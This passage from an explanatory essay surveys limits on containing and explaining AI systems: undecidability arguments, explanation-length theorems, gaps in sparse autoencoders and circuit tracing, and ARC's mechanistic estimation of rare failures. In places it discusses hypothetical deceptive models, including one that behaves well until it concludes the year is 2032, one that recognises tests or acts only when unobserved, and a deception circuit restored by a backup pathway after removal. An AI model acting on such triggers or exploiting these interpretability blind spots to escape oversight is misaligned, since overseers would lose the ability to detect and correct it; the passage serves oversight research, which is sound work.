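But overseers don't need a checker that works on every program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), compares the situation to mathematics, where people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every statement. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that engineers make reliable calculators, although no general method can recognise every program that behaves like one. Even *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which doubts that people can contain powerful AI, notes that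 the impossibility proof covers only arbitrary programs. The same limitation affects *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, a more recent paper that uses Turing's and Gödel's theorems to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI will be unpredictable.

The assumption that a superintelligence could run any program is more important. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that language models can already do this if they have somewhere to store data, and they think developers therefore have to show why a given model is safe. CSER replies that a person with pencil and paper could also run any program, but this doesn't make people unpredictable in principle, because they choose what to do for reasons. Even if nobody knows whether a customer's code will stop, an agent that runs it is dangerous in the way the proof requires only if the agent's own harmful action depends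 on whether the code stops.

Real systems also have time limits. An agent that has to end every job after ten hours is certain to stop. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) want developers to build a guarantee of stopping into the system. They agree that nobody can check alignment for arbitrary models, but argue that developers could assemble an AI from operations already proved to be aligned. This would avoid the theoretical barrier, but it wouldn't help with a network already produced by ordinary training, and someone would still have to define alignment precisely. Even with a time limit, there may be far too many inputs to check.

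Mathematicians can sometimes prove whether a particular program will stop, even though no method can do this for every program. The busy beaver problem is a good example. It concerns Turing machines, which are very simple computers that follow a fixed table of rules for reading and writing symbols on a tape. The problem is to find the longest that any machine with a given number of internal states can run on a blank tape, among those that eventually stop. No program can solve this for every number of states. In 2021 Alfonseca and colleagues used the problem to illustrate how hard containment would be, and noted that it was still unknown whether about 40 machines with only five states ever stop.

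Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, have now settled all of them, proving for each of 181,385,789 five-state machines whether it stops. The longest-running machine that stops does so after 47,176,870 steps. General methods dealt with all but 13 machines, which needed individual proofs. One of these, Skelet #1, falls into a repeating pattern only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps. A computer running a trillion steps per second would take more than 10^32 years to get that far, so the researchers had to understand how the machine works to find this out.

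Less encouragingly, the example also shows how much work understanding can take. A five-state machine has only ten rules, which anyone can read in a minute, yet the problem took decades to solve, and the computer-checked proof for one machine is almost 7,000 lines long. When Blanchard and colleagues published their result, nobody knew whether some six-state machines stop. One machine with 744 states stops if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is false, so proving that it runs forever would prove the hypothesis. For another, with 748 states, it is impossible to settle from the standard axioms of mathematics whether it ever stops, unless those axioms contradict each other. A single program's behavior can therefore also be beyond what we can prove, but nobody has shown that the safety of any practical AI depends on such a program.

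### How long a complete explanation has to be

Other limits concern the length of an explanation. The Kolmogorov complexity of something is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A program that stores a million random bits and returns the bit at any requested position has a complexity of about a million bits, because random bits have no pattern that a shorter program could exploit.

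In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) proves that any explanation significantly simpler than a model must be wrong about some inputs. If a shorter explanation gave the right output for every input, it would be a shorter program for the model, which is impossible by definition. An explanation half as long as the million-bit program must therefore get some positions wrong. Rao also shows that an explanation can be much simpler if it only has to be accurate in a limited region. Someone who asks only about the first ten positions needs just ten bits. The theorem doesn't show that the errors in a simple explanation are common or important.

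Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, a paper from May, prove a related result that also takes account of how well the AI performs. They conclude that four conditions can't all be true:

- The AI works in a complex environment, where even the shortest programs for producing the right outputs from the inputs are long.
- The AI performs well, so it gives the right outputs a high probability.
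- People can interpret the explanation of the AI.
- The explanation is completely faithful, so a computer can use it to calculate the probability of every output as precisely as anyone likes.

Interpretability is hard to define mathematically, so Suzuki and Wang use shortness as a stand-in. A short explanation can still be incomprehensible, but nobody can understand one that is too long to read, so if a short explanation is impossible, an interpretable one is too. They calculate that a person reading English day and night takes in about 4 billion bits a year. The weights of a small model are a completely faithful explanation of what it does, but a billion weights of 16 bits each would take four years to read at that rate, so they are not an interpretable explanation.

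Apart from a small correction and a constant, their theorem is:

surprise + length of explanation ≥ complexity of the right output

All three quantities are in bits. If the AI gives the right output a probability of 1/1,024, the surprise is 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2^10. The proof works by turning the explanation into a program:

1. A completely faithful explanation lets a computer calculate the probability of every possible output.
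2. The computer uses these probabilities to give each output a code word, with shorter code words for likelier outputs. An output with a probability of 1/1,024 gets one of about 10 bits.
3. The explanation and the right output's code word, together with a fixed decoding program, are enough to produce the right output.
4. By definition, no program that produces this output can be shorter than the output's complexity.

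Suppose the only right answer to a question is a particular string of 10,000 random bits. If an AI has memorised the string well enough to give it a probability of 1/1,024, a completely faithful explanation of the AI needs about 9,960 bits, ignoring the constant, so it has to contain, in effect, the string itself. An AI that knows nothing about the answer might treat all strings of that length as equally likely. One sentence can explain this AI completely, but the AI's surprise at the right answer is 10,000 bits.

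The theorem is correct, but how far it applies in practice is uncertain, because nobody can calculate the complexity of a real environment such as conversation. Suzuki and Wang hypothesize that no short program could do what large models do. The bound for a single input is also modest, because a program can always produce an answer by storing and printing it. The complexity of a 1,000-word answer therefore can't be much greater than its length, so the theorem never requires an explanation much longer than 1,000 words for that input. For the program with a million stored bits, each answer is one bit long, so the theorem requires almost no explanation for any single answer, although a complete explanation of the program needs about a million bits.

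The inequality alone therefore doesn't prove that a complete explanation of a chatbot's answers would be too long to read. Suzuki and Wang note that it also applies if the output is defined to include the model's internal states. That output would be far longer, so the bound could be much higher. This makes the theorem more relevant to a complete mechanistic account than to an account of the answers alone.

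Suzuki and Wang recommend giving up on completely faithful explanations and explaining only the parts of an AI's behaviour that matter for its use. They also mention replacing the AI with a simpler model that people can explain completely, though it would perform somewhat worse. They leave open how reliable a partial explanation can be.

The million-bit program shows why this varies from one property to another. It only ever returns a stored bit, so one sentence is enough to explain why it never returns anything except 0 or 1. Whether it contains an odd number of 1s is also a yes-or-no question, but the answer depends on every bit in the list. Nobody knows whether "this model never forms a plan to deceive the user" is more like the first property or the second. Developers might be able to make it more like the first by designing models so that a few identifiable parts control every plan,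 but ordinary training doesn't guarantee that structure.

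## How much of a model current explanations leave out

Researchers are still far from a complete explanation of a large model, and such an explanation may be too long for anyone to read. They can measure how far by checking how accurately an explanation reconstructs the model's activations, how well the model performs when the explanation replaces part of it, or how often readers can make sense of a trace of the computation. The same explanation can do very well on one of these measures and badly on another.

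### Running a model on its explanation

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features to reconstruct GPT-4's activations at a single point, five-sixths of the way through the model. When they replaced the real activations with the reconstructed ones, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with only a tenth of the compute.

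The usual way of scoring such a substitution gave the same autoencoder 98.2%. This method compares the increase in the model's loss (its prediction error) from the substitution with the increase from setting every activation at that point to zero. Suppose, for illustration, that GPT-4's loss is normally 2.00, and that it rises to 2.18 with the autoencoder and to 12.00 with zeros. The autoencoder adds 0.18 and the zeros add 10, so the autoencoder avoids 98.2% of the increase. But setting activations to zero raises the loss so much that even a poor explanation scores well, which is why Gao's team preferred the comparison with training compute.

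Errors can also build up when researchers make replacements at more than one point. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced the neurons in every layer at once with features from a cross-layer transcoder. This tool resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict a layer's output from its input, and a feature in one layer can contribute to the output of every later layer. This lets researchers trace how features activate one another. In a research model with 18 layers, the version built from features chose the same next token as the original 50% of the time. The team excluded easy tokens by testing only those that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. On the other hand, they didn't replace the attention heads.

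*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a similar replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters agreed with the original on 98.7% of tokens. The prompts came from the paper's own tasks rather than from varied text, so this result doesn't mean that coverage nearly doubled in a year.

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add whatever the transcoder got wrong back in as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. The patched copy then gives exactly the original's output, and the researchers draw a graph of what influenced what. They give the graph two scores:

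- Completeness is the share of the input to important nodes that comes from features or from the prompt, and not from error nodes.
- The replacement score is the share of the influence on the answer that travels from the prompt without passing through any error node.

The replacement score is stricter than completeness because the share of influence free of error nodes shrinks with each step along a path. If every node gets 80% of its input from interpretable sources, 64% of the influence is free of error nodes after two steps, and 51% after three. A representative graph from the 18-layer model had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61.

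*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) reported 0.90 and 0.62 for Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters. The models and prompts were different, so this is only rough evidence of progress. The paper's transcoder left 27% of the variance in the layers' outputs across inputs unexplained. The comparable errors in 2025 were 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, though Anthropic used many more features.

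These averages hide large differences between layers. When Zhuo and colleagues gave every layer of Qwen3-8B the same number of active features, the unexplained share was under 4% in the last layer and over 40% in layers 15 to 19 of 36. Their new method can assign more features to the difficult layers, but it lowered the unexplained share there by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points.

None of these scores covers attention, which determines which earlier tokens a model draws on. Ameisen and colleagues copy the attention patterns from the original model without explaining them. When they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to choose the year the Second World War ended from three options, their graph showed that the model answered "B" because a feature had marked B as the correct option. It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer. A graph could score perfectly on completeness and still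 omit the step people most wanted to understand.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that their graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku provided satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The one-quarter figure depends on what the researchers found satisfying, so it can't be compared with a completeness of 0.80, which only measures how much of the graph consists of things that someone could try to interpret.

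### Why a small remainder can matter

In the forum discussion *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, one participant argues that an explanation can account for a high share of a model's performance and still be almost worthless. Most of predicting text is easy, such as getting the grammar right. The small version of GPT-2 already closes most of the performance gap between a model whose parts output only their averages and GPT-4. An explanation could therefore account for most of GPT-4's performance without explaining anything that makes it more capable than GPT-2. The participant roughly estimates that an explanation covering less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would predict text no better than GPT-3.5 does.

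Another participant replies that the safety-relevant difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 probably lies in a few crucial places, so researchers might explain those places without explaining 99% of everything. Some of the lost performance may also come from the test, because replacing one part of the model gives the other parts inputs unlike any they received in training, and they may handle these badly even if the explanation is good. The first participant sees no reason to assume the test is at fault when the explanation could be wrong.

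An explanation could reconstruct 90% of the variance in Claude's activations and still miss nearly everything the model relies on to answer questions that require an unstated step. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a set of internal patterns, each linked to a word that the model might go on to say. The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, reports that these patterns never account for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. Deleting the ten most active patterns at each point across a wide band of layers reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on multi-step questions from near-perfect to almost zero. One such question asks how many legs the animal that spins webs has, which requires first working out that the animal is a spider. The model could still answer ordinary multiple-choice questions and judge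 the sentiment of a text about as well as before.

An explanation may also leave out a large part of a model without harm. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) notes that even short transcripts can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, and that many features concern syntax or specific word choices. Someone looking for deception would lose little if most of the missing features were like these.

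But the methods are most likely to miss rare features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with artificial data whose true features were known. The data had 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. The most common features appeared about once in 16 samples and the rarest about once in 300,000. Four leading types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance, but three found only 7–9% of the features and the fourth found 43%. Nearly all the features they found were common ones.

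Autoencoders miss rare features because training rewards them for explaining variance. A feature that appears 20,000 times less often than another contributes roughly 20,000 times less variance, so missing it barely increases the training loss. When Korznikov and colleagues made all the features equally common, the best type of autoencoder found 99.9% of them, but the other three types still found almost none.

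Real models are also harder to explain on unusual inputs. Ameisen and colleagues tried to trace why Claude refused a request for malware written in scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't find the source of the refusal. An overseer would have the same difficulty with a strange input that led a model to do something dangerous.

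### Convincing labels

An explanation can also be wrong about the part it claims to cover. An interpretability illusion is an explanation that looks right on the examples someone has checked but fails on others. Gao's team at OpenAI describe a feature that activates at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "the word 'stop'" scored high on an automated test because it covers every place where the feature is active. The test put too little weight on the many places where "stop" appears but the feature is inactive.

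Mislabelled features are easier to catch in arithmetic, because researchers can try every case. Ameisen and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and found that some labels they had based only on ordinary text were wrong. One feature that had seemed to stand for sums ending in 5 actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Both labels fit 16 + 29, but only the wrong one predicts that the feature will be active for 12 + 33. Researchers can't run this check on a feature that seems to stand for deception or refusal, because nobody can list every possible case.

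Researchers can even find convincing features in a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues replaced the weights of language models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers of similar size. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of both the real and the randomised models, and sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. Another language model wrote an explanation of each feature and then used it to judge which words in a text activated the feature. For the largest model, the explanations scored about as well on the randomised versions as on the real one. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where the same word had a different random code each time it appeared.

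One possible reason is that the structure comes from the text. Even a random network turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an autoencoder can find features for individual words. Heap and colleagues found that the randomised models' features usually responded to one or a few words, while features in the later layers of the real models responded to a wider range. The real models also scored noticeably higher at the smallest sizes, and other researchers found a clear gap in one-layer models and in models trained on chess. The result therefore means that a high score doesn't prove understanding, but it doesn't show that features from real models are meaningless.

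Korznikov and colleagues did a related experiment on real language models, but made parts of the autoencoder random and left the model alone. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay within about 37 degrees of a random starting point. These handicapped autoencoders did almost as well as normal ones on four standard tests:

| Test | Normal autoencoder | Partly random autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
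| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well explanations predict a feature's activity | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a chosen concept with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Even with the 37-degree limit, these autoencoders could still learn a good deal. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any particular feature. Turning it by 37 degrees can raise its cosine similarity with that feature from about 0 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction. So the scores of these limited autoencoders don't prove that normal autoencoders learn nothing more.

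Interventions test an explanation more strongly than labels do. Ameisen and colleagues deleted features and measured the effect on later ones. The influence their graphs predicted correlated with the measured effect at 0.72. They also made identical changes to the original model and the patched copy. The effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 after one layer, but diverged much more over subsequent layers. This matters for predicting plans because a graph that is right about each short step may still be wrong about the result of a long chain of them.

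### Several circuits for one behaviour

Two mechanisms can produce the same behaviour on every input that anyone has tried. The small agent described earlier edits its timing script when it is stuck and has permission. A neuron checks this by computing max(0, a + b − 1), where *a* and *b* are each 1 if the corresponding condition holds and 0 otherwise. Taking the smaller of *a* and *b* would produce the same behaviour, but an intervention can distinguish the two mechanisms. If someone sets both inputs to 0.6, the original neuron outputs 0.2 and the alternative outputs 0.6. The strength of editing is double the output, so it is 0.4 with the original and 1.2 with the alternative. The strength of optimising is always 1, so the agent edits the script only with the alternative. Large models allow far more rival explanations, and researchers can't try every intervention that might distinguish them.

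Barez and colleagues describe attempts to explain networks that had learned group operations, which are mathematical operations such as addition and combining rotations. In 2023 one team explained how the networks computed these operations. In 2024 a second team argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another. A third team then showed that both were incomplete and gave a broader explanation that included them. Science normally improves this way, and the first two explanations were partly right. But they were incomplete even though they came from careful work on networks far simpler than a language model.

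The circuit researchers find can also depend on the tool they use. Ameisen and colleagues asked a model which country is to Copenhagen as Croatia is to Zagreb. When they trained a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph contained a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this chain to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it leaves out a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other. If the original model contains this loop, the shorter graph is wrong about how the model works.

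Tests meant to choose between circuits have similar problems. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) found that two circuits can differ in how well they reproduce the model's behaviour even when both overlap heavily with a known circuit. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* re-examined the 2022 circuit for completing a sentence with the right name, which reportedly kept 87% of the full model's performance when everything outside the circuit was held at its average value. The later paper reproduced the 87% only when it calculated these averages from about four prompts. With more prompts the score rose, probably because averages from so few had pushed the model towards particular wrong answers. The order of the names in the sentence also affected the score. The circuit may be better than its published figure suggests, but that figure depended on the number of prompts averaged,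 which few readers would think to check.

### When the model compensates

Researchers call the compensation mentioned earlier, in which other parts of a model make up for a deleted one, self-repair. Suppose the small agent had a backup neuron that became active only when the main one was silent and the agent was both stuck and permitted to edit the script. Deleting either neuron alone would change nothing, because the backup would take over if the main neuron were deleted, and the main neuron would still work if the backup were deleted. Someone who tested the neurons one at a time would conclude that neither caused the editing.

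Testing parts in combination would solve this, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A model with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million groups of three. Deleting one part and looking for others that become more active requires fewer tests. This would expose the backup neuron in the example, but the results would be harder to interpret if hundreds of parts each changed slightly.

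Self-repair can also undo a safety fix. Barez and colleagues imagine developers who report that they have completely removed a circuit for deception, although a backup pathway has formed since the removal. Testing the model right after the removal wouldn't reveal a pathway that formed later, for instance during further training.

### From explaining a behaviour to controlling it

The survey by Barez and colleagues, published in November 2026, treats incompleteness as a basic difficulty because any translation from a network's computations into concepts that people understand loses information. Nobody knows how much it loses, since measuring the loss would require understanding the original computations. The computing power required is another obstacle. Training cross-layer transcoders for a model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of GPU-hours, and the most capable models are far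 larger.

The survey recommends that researchers state exactly what they examined. For example, a team that has examined 30% of a model's computation should report that it found no circuit for deception among, say, the connections with the top 10% of influence scores, rather than conclude that the model has no such circuit. Even a thorough search of a replacement model doesn't rule out such a circuit in the original, which may compute the same outputs differently.

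Explaining a behaviour is also not enough to control it. Developers who understand the circuit that makes a model refuse dangerous requests can check it and try to strengthen it, but they can't learn from it which requests the model ought to refuse. Even an intervention that works in the laboratory may fail in use. One common method is to add a steering vector, a direction like those found with representation engineering. Barez and colleagues report that these vectors often work less well on inputs unlike those used to create them. A vector that reduces abuse in standard tests may do little about abuse in new slang or another language. It produces no error message when it stops working, so developers will notice only if they also monitor the model's behaviour.

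## Whether an explanation can be shown to miss nothing important

An explanation that covers 90% of a model is reassuring only if the other 10% doesn't matter, and a coverage score doesn't show whether it does. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI safety, instead tests whether an explanation can be used to work out a model's performance from its weights, without running it on examples. Someone who knows why a model performs well should be able to do this. If the answer is wrong, the explanation has left out something that affects performance.

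ARC calls such an answer a mechanistic estimate. In *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks released in January 2026, ARC treats an explanation of a model as a mechanistic estimate of the model's loss, or in practice its accuracy. These estimates can be very crude. For example, someone who hasn't analyzed a network that chooses between ten numbers might estimate that it is right 10% of the time. ARC therefore grades estimates in two ways.

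### Squared error and surprise

The simpler way to grade a mechanistic estimate is to compare it with sampling, which means running the model on random inputs and counting how often it is right. If the model's true accuracy is 95%, the expected squared error after N samples is 0.95 × 0.05 / N. With 10,000 samples the result is typically off by about 0.2 percentage points, and cutting this to 0.02 points takes a million samples. A mechanistic estimate is competitive with sampling if its squared error is no larger for the same amount of computation. An estimate could be right about one network by luck, so ARC averages the error over many networks.

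The other grade, surprise accounting, counts coincidences in bits. A check with an even chance of passing or failing adds one bit, and a result with a 1 in 1,024 chance adds ten. The total is the surprise in the explanation's steps plus any surprise that remains about the model's performance given the explanation.

ARC compares this total with the amount of optimisation used to choose the model. Picking the best of 1,024 random networks is ten bits of optimisation, so a 1-in-1,024 coincidence in the chosen network needs no further explanation. ARC considers a model fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than the optimisation.

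### From 10 parameters to 432

ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For the list 3, 8, 5, the answer is the third position. The network reads the numbers one at a time and updates a few neurons after each. At the end it gives every position a score, and its answer is the position with the highest score.

The smallest of these networks has two neurons and 10 parameters. It reads only two numbers, so it has to find the smaller one, and it is wrong about once in 13,000 lists. ARC also built a perfect version by hand, which shows how the method works:

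1. After the first number, x, neuron A is max(0, x) and neuron B is max(0, −x).
2. After the second number, y, the new A is max(0, y − A + B) and the new B is max(0, A − B − y), using the old values of A and B on the right.
3. The first position scores A − B, and the second scores B − A.

With inputs 3 and 5, A is initially 3 and B is 0. Then A becomes 2 and B stays at 0. The first position scores 2 and the second scores −2, so the network correctly picks the 3.

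The trained network has the same pattern of positive and negative weights, but their sizes are slightly off. Its neurons only multiply, add and replace negative values with 0, so the difference between its two scores is piecewise linear. The plane with coordinates x and y divides into six wedges that meet at the origin. Within each wedge, the difference is ax − by, where a and b are fixed positive numbers.

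In four of the wedges, a and b differ in a direction that can't change the answer. The line x = y runs through the other two, where a and b match to about 1 part in 2,048. The network can therefore make mistakes only when the two numbers are nearly equal, such as 1.0000 and 1.0002. ARC draws the numbers from a bell curve, which makes every direction on the plane equally likely. The share of inputs between the line x = y and the network's dividing line is therefore 1 in 2π × 2,048, or about 1 in 13,000. This is very close to the error rate ARC measured. The deduction took a handful of calculations instead of the tens of thousands of runs that sampling would have taken.

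The same steps give the surprise:

| Step | Surprise in bits |
|---|---|
| Check the signs of all 10 weights, and whether four of them are larger or smaller than 1 in size | 14 |
| Check which of a and b is larger in the four harmless wedges | 4 |
| Check that a and b match to 1 part in 2,048 in the other two wedges | 22 |
| Surprise left in the error rate | about 0 |
| Total | about 40 |

ARC thinks training plausibly applied about 40 bits of optimisation, because training probably had to tune a and b to match so closely. On that basis, ARC considers the network fully understood. The comparison is less exact than the table suggests, because nobody has measured the optimisation directly.

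Checking every region stops working for larger networks because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. The next network has 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC found approximate symmetries in it, which let one check replace several. The resulting estimate was roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it "more-or-less" fully understands this network, but is less sure than it was about the previous one.

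The analysis breaks down at 432 parameters, in a network that has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out approximately what five of the neurons do. Neuron 2 holds the largest number before the latest one, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. After the network reads the 8 in the list 3, 8, 5, neuron 2 holds 3 and neuron 4 holds 5. After it reads the final 5, neuron 2 holds 8 and neuron 4 holds 0. Neurons 1 and 6, with help from neuron 7, calculate what the largest number would be if one recent number were missing. This is useful because leaving the 8 out of 3, 8, 5 gives 5, the second-largest number.

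ARC could go no further, for three reasons:

- Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections, so ARC couldn't isolate small groups of them.
- ARC used the same idea to build a network by hand with 22 neurons and 99% accuracy, but couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to neurons in this one.
- The descriptions of the five neurons are approximate, and ARC hasn't tracked how the errors add up. They grow as the neurons become more complex.

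Soares's test is to write a program that does what a trained model does, and ARC passed it with the handmade network. That network was more accurate than the trained model, but ARC still couldn't explain how the trained model worked, so people can know a good way to do a task without knowing how a particular network does it.

ARC challenged others to estimate this network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does. Several readers tried in a forum discussion, *Okay, you successfully nerd-sniped me into interpreting the model*. One found a simple formula that accounts for 99.2% of the variance in four neurons, but hadn't examined ten of the others. Another found that deleting almost any neuron badly hurt accuracy, and split the network's behaviour into cases in which it is linear. A commenter asked this reader to turn the argument into an estimate of accuracy by deducing correlations from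 the weights instead of observing them. The reader posted more analysis, but no estimate that matches sampling. Nobody appears to have met the challenge since. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (June 2026), ARC still described trained networks as challenging "even for tiny models".

### The matching sampling principle

ARC nevertheless conjectures that mechanistic estimates never have to do worse than sampling. It set out this "matching sampling principle" in *Competing with sampling* (2025). According to the conjecture, every network architecture has an estimator, and every set of weights has an explanation not much longer than the weights themselves. Given that explanation, the estimator should meet these conditions for every N:

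- It takes about as long as running the network on N inputs, or less.
- Its average squared error is at most the variance of the network's output divided by N, which is what N random samples would achieve.
- It is mechanistic.

An explanation could give the estimator the right answer just by stating it. To prevent this, ARC requires the estimator to do well on average over randomly chosen questions about the network, since a short explanation can't contain all the answers.

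ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but one of its researchers offers a rule of thumb in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), which is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose a network has 20 yes-or-no inputs, which allow 1,048,576 combinations, and a rough argument gives an average output of 0. Someone then tests 100 combinations and gets 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator would keep the estimate of 0 for the untested combinations, which gives an average of 100/1,048,576, or about 0.0001. If the network really does output 1 every time, ARC expects that a short explanation of this exists, and the estimator can answer 1 only after receiving that explanation.

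This sounds perverse for an ordinary network, but it makes sense for a deceptive one that can recognise tests.

ARC believes the conjecture because it thinks unlikely patterns have causes. For example, a circuit with 100 yes-or-no inputs might be expected to output a 1 half the time but do so only 49% of the time. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. If the output depends on only ten of the inputs, an explanation can include that fact, and the estimator can then get the exact figure by trying all 1,024 combinations of those ten. If there isn't time to try them all, it can try some and count the rest as evenly split.

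ARC doesn't expect people to understand these explanations. An algorithm would use them to calculate an answer, so they could be as long as the network's weights and just as hard to read. Suzuki and Wang's theorem is no obstacle, because it concerns explanations short enough to read. But people would get only the answers to the questions they asked. An estimate of how often a model deceives its user would be very useful to an overseer, but it wouldn't describe the model's plan.

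### Catastrophes too rare to sample

ARC cares about matching sampling because sampling is nearly useless for rare events. A billion test runs will probably miss a failure that occurs once in a trillion runs, and that failure may become common when the model's circumstances change. Matching sampling would be a modest achievement if the aim were only to measure accuracy.

In his 2025 talk *Low probability estimation*, ARC's Jacob Hilton describes a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could show it newspapers with false dates, but a capable model would notice details that didn't fit. Hilton suggests randomising the details that testers can't forge convincingly, such as the name of the president. Some combination of these details might convince the model, and an algorithm that examined its internals could estimate how often this would happen, even if no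 test run triggered the bad behaviour.

*Competing with sampling* shows how much it could help to know a model's structure. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 1 in 10^18, so finding one by sampling would take about 10^18 runs. Someone who knows the structure can measure each condition separately, with a total of about three million runs, or fewer if they also understand what makes each condition hold.

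The estimate depends heavily on the three conditions being independent. If all three hold whenever the model classifies its situation as unobserved, the true probability could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. Measuring the conditions separately would not reveal this link. ARC's proposal therefore needs an explanation that would show any such link, and finding one is the same problem as finding an explanation that leaves out nothing important.

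In ARC's early experiments with language models, methods that don't depend on such explanations worked best. Hilton's team used transformers with one to four layers and picked output words with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They measured the true probabilities with a billion runs, but gave each method only as much computation as about 100,000 runs. Their best method based on internals split the model's final activations for each input into two pieces and recombined pieces from different inputs. This turns 100,000 real examples into ten billion artificial ones, on the assumption that the pieces are independent. The method beat ordinary sampling, but importance sampling did better still. Importance sampling draws inputs that make the rare word more likely, then corrects the estimated probability to account for that choice of inputs.

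### Networks with random weights

ARC then turned to untrained networks, reasoning that every network starts out random and that a method for random networks could be updated with each step of training. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (May 2026) estimates the average output of multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which each layer multiplies the previous layer's activations by weights and replaces negative results with 0.

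The method, cumulant propagation, calculates statistics of the activations one layer at a time, without running the network. The calculation is easy for a single neuron. If the neuron's input follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, its average output after negative values are set to 0 is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Sampling would typically need about 340,000 runs to get within 0.001 of this average.

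Estimating a circuit's average output gets harder when neurons share inputs. Suppose a circuit outputs 1 when "p and q" and "q and r" are both true, and p, q and r are each independently true half the time. Each half of the condition is true a quarter of the time, so treating the halves as independent gives 1/16. The right answer is 1/8, because both halves depend on q. Cumulants are statistics that capture such links. They include averages, variances, correlations between pairs of neurons, and more complicated relationships among three or more. Tracking more of them gives a better estimate but takes more computation.

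ARC proved that its best algorithm is faster than sampling by a factor of the width for very wide networks of a fixed depth. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, its methods beat sampling over a ten-million-fold range of computing budgets, in some cases with less than a hundredth of the computation. With about as much computation as N samples would need, the algorithm also sometimes came within 30% of the right answer for rare events with probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N.

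The advantage disappears in deep networks, so in June ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd began a public contest to improve the methods. The first prize round used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons. The best methods in that round were mostly variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). For the next round, which closed in October, the organisers made the networks four times wider and half as deep to help cumulant methods compete.

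A contestant who blogs as jamesrahenry collected the entrants' findings from the first prize round. One team calculated that even a perfect version of the standard formula method would have placed only about fifth. Another found that neurons active once in a thousand inputs had a disproportionate effect on later layers, and that ignoring slightly too many of them doubled the error. Two teams independently discovered that multiplying the formula's answer by about 0.992 made it three times better, but nobody could derive the number. This correction suggests that the formula misses something systematic, even in an untrained network. The teams found it by trial and error, so by ARC's standard it isn't part of an explanation.

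*Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) presents ARC's estimators for several other random problems, such as counting the ways to satisfy a random list of logical conditions. None of these problems has learned parameters. ARC had hoped for a stronger principle, that some mechanistic estimator always strictly beats sampling. The squared error of sampling with N samples shrinks like 1/N, so the sum of these errors over N = 1, 2, 3, ... grows without limit. ARC conjectured that a mechanistic estimator could always keep the corresponding sum finite. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, December 2026) reported that this is true for several problems but false in general. An internal OpenAI model found the counterexample and the disproof. The original principle, which only requires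 matching sampling, is still open.

### What trained networks add

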